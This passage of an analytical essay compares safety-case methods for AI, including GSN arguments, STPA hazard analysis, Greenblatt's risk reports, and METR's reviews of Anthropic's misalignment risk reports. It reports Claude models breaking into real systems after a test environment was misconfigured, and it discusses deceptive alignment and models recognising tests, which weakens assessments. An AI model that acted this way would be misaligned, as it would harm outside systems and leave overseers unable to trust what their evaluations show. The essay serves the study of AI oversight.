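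Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a model and assess its safety over a fixed period of use. Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of this approach. They think such a case amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and found none. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds at a propeller is only one of many steps. An AI developer also makes early decisions that affect safety, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data. After training, it has to rely more on safeguards around the model. Leveson makes a similar objection to arguing after the fact, although Feakins and colleagues are on the other side of her dispute.

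Practice has moved some way towards what they want. Anthropic's August report includes a claim about the processes used to train its models, and the report covers use of the models inside the company as well as by customers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reached a similar view after assessing risk across whole companies. It found periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Neither development shows that a safety argument led anyone to change how a model was trained.

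Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its scale, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model towards a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when somebody can foresee that much damage, and who decides. Leveson's definitions help a little, because under them a system state that could lead to a listed loss is a hazard, however mild its usual effects. A chatbot's habit of flattering its users would count if psychological harm were a listed loss. People would still disagree, but they would know that they disagreed about which losses to list.

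Another criticism is of a published template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. GSN allows this structure, but the claim is far too broad for any single set of test results to support.

### The York alternative

Feakins and colleagues would start with ordinary risk management, in which a "risk owner" decides whether to accept whatever risk the developer cannot remove. Their example is a model's ability to help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ability comes from the training data, and they think there is too much data for the developer to remove the danger entirely. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined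 to flatter, so the risk owner has to accept or address that side effect.

They then draw an argument in GSN whose top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events below this claim, the weapons capability and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different aims. Each event has claims under it about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence supporting each claim.

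The example shows how an argument could cover a model's whole lifecycle, but it could not justify releasing a model. Feakins and colleagues describe the two events as examples out of many. The system is generic, and the evidence comes from a dozen publications, including an essay on how likely deceptive alignment is. A real case would need results for the specific model.

The choice of events also shows why the method of finding hazards matters. In Leveson's terms, deceptive alignment is a possible cause of harm, not a hazard, so she would keep it off the initial list. A model with no hidden aims could still do serious damage by misunderstanding its situation, and a diagram that begins with deceptive alignment has no obvious place for that case.

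### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a version of Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias on Redwood Research's blog in 2025. He argued that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking because they would be arguing that a model is safe. He expected the pressure to be worse in AI, since a company that failed to make a good case would very likely carry on anyway, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

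He proposed that companies publish a risk report instead. It would contain all the significant evidence about current and near-future risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, and would identify dangers that the evidence is too weak to rule out. Its authors would not have to estimate the overall risk. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review the full version and comment on anything the company removed from the public version.

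Greenblatt considered a serious objection to his own proposal. If evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, a risk report may conclude that "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to continue. With a safety case, the same lack of evidence should lead to the conclusion that "the company cannot show that this is safe". He agreed that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, but expected companies to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubted that exposing a bad case would provoke strong action. He was willing to include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

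Part of his prediction about companies has some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's revised policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Dropping a commitment to stop makes it easier to imagine a company carrying on after a failed safety case, though the two are not the same.

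There is less support for the claim about researchers' thinking. One reader replied on the Redwood Research blog that the name would hardly affect what people wrote, and that authors unwilling to discuss extreme dangers in a safety case would be no more willing in a risk report. Greenblatt himself accepted that companies might play down their problems in either document. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and they think his objection applies to the AI safety cases that they also criticise. As with Leveson's original complaint, nobody in the exchange had measured the effect.

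After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave proposed a similar change of name, from "safety cases" to "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence kept the old name. Clymer and colleagues have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise this suggestion because the risk case was meant to replace the safety case and industry authorities had rejected it. But if Clymer and colleagues mean a separate argument that the AI model is dangerous, they are proposing something like Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, and the ministry's decision to keep a name is no reason to avoid that.

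### When nobody can specify the behaviour

Researchers on Leveson's side have also tried to apply system safety to AI. Feakins and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe's 2022 paper *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* as part of a shift towards analysing people and organisations as well as equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour structured argument, have called for new methods of hazard analysis for AI. Existing methods struggle partly because developers train a model instead of writing rules for what it should do in each situation.

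If the makers of the insulin pump replaced its dosing formula with a neural network trained on patients' records, engineers could no longer look in the code for the line that lowers an old reading by 0.2 mmol/L a minute, because the network has no such line. They could still write the safety constraint on correction doses, but they could only check compliance by sampling the network's behaviour.

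They could enforce part of the constraint by placing a short conventional program between the network and the motor to block any correction larger than the old formula allows. Engineers can specify and test such a program, so the hazard analysis and the argument could both rely on it and assume much less about the network. Like the formula, the program would not account for evening runs, but people could find that flaw without understanding the network.

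This works because the pump has one dangerous command, and that command includes a number. A general-purpose AI agent with access to a computer can issue almost any command, and the danger may depend on facts that no simple program can check. Anthropic described an example in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and asked them to carry out cybersecurity tasks. A misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet, and in four incidents the models broke into real systems.

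Mowshowitz also relays Calvin's criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. In its September assessment, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

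STPA would allow for both explanations. An analyst could treat the model as a controller and "attack the target" as a command that is unsafe when the target is real. In one loss scenario, the model misunderstands its situation because the engineers gave it false information. In another, it receives correct feedback but gives it too little weight. The engineers are controllers too, and they wrongly believed that they had isolated the test. The analysis would lead to constraints on both the model and the engineers, such as a rule that nobody may start a test until a separate check confirms that the environment cannot reach outside systems.

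That reading was made after the event, like the STPA accounts of Warsaw and the 737 MAX, so it is not evidence that a team would have written the scenario beforehand. It does suggest that hazard analysis remains useful when a model's behaviour is unspecified, because much of the surrounding system consists of people, permissions and network connections that a company can specify. STPA helps less with the model itself. "The model gives the feedback too little weight" is a clear scenario, but engineers cannot correct it by changing a formula, and after retraining the model they would again have only samples of its behaviour to judge it by.

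A structured argument runs into difficulty at the same point. For the original pump, the argument broke each claim into more specific ones, down to a line of code and a test. A claim that a model will not attack real systems cannot be traced to a line of code in this way, so the developer has to argue from tests, from safeguards outside the model or from the model's inability to do much harm.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

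Anthropic has been writing arguments of this sort since at least October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from misalignment in its deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. The August 2026 report has the title Greenblatt wanted, but its section on misalignment is built on eight claims, almost all of them reassuring. In shortened form, they are:

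1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
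7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low.

This is a structured argument, although Anthropic doesn't call it one. Claim 7 plays the same role as "the list of hazards is complete" in the pump's argument. Anthropic devotes about two of the report's 186 pages to it, and about twelve to Claim 3. Claim 3 has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of the training actually used, and an alignment assessment of the models. Anthropic judges that each support alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

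That step is sound only if the four supports are fairly independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a model being misaligned start out even, and that each support is three times as likely to look good if the model is aligned. If all four look good and are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to 1 in 82. If a single flaw could make all four look good together, they count as one support, and the probability is 1 in 4. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be a flaw of this kind. It would weaken the alignment assessment and any experience with earlier models that came from tests.

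METR reviewed this section in October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed low risk in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reason is in effect an inability argument, so it will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse.

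One gap was in the public evidence. Anthropic left some examples out of the published version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would suppose. A more serious gap was in the reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A low estimate from such methods is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if the company reports it accurately.

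METR (2026) had explicitly separated these two kinds of fault in March, when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested there could be more.

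Unlike an insulin pump, an AI model can recognise a test, which affects how a pass scores on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of how well evidence discriminates. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes, while a misaligned one passes only when it recognises the test. A pass then scores 0.82 out of a maximum of 1 if the misaligned model recognises one test in ten, but 0.05 if it recognises nine in ten. Running many more tests of the same kind may not help much if the model recognises them by the same signs.

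METR still agreed in March that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is not available before release, and weeks of use are a much shorter record than the 30 years of flying that led people to assume the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

In both reviews, METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting some of the grounds for it because Anthropic had written those grounds down, which is the benefit defenders of structured argument promise. The reviews are less reassuring about whether anyone has adequate methods for the underlying analysis. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role but worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model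 might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra's worry closely resembles Leveson's 2014 complaint that regulators were setting goals before engineers could tell whether a design met them.

Cotra argues that companies should publish their evidence because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot examine. Reviewers' access has been uneven. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*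 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of the basis for these judgements because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.
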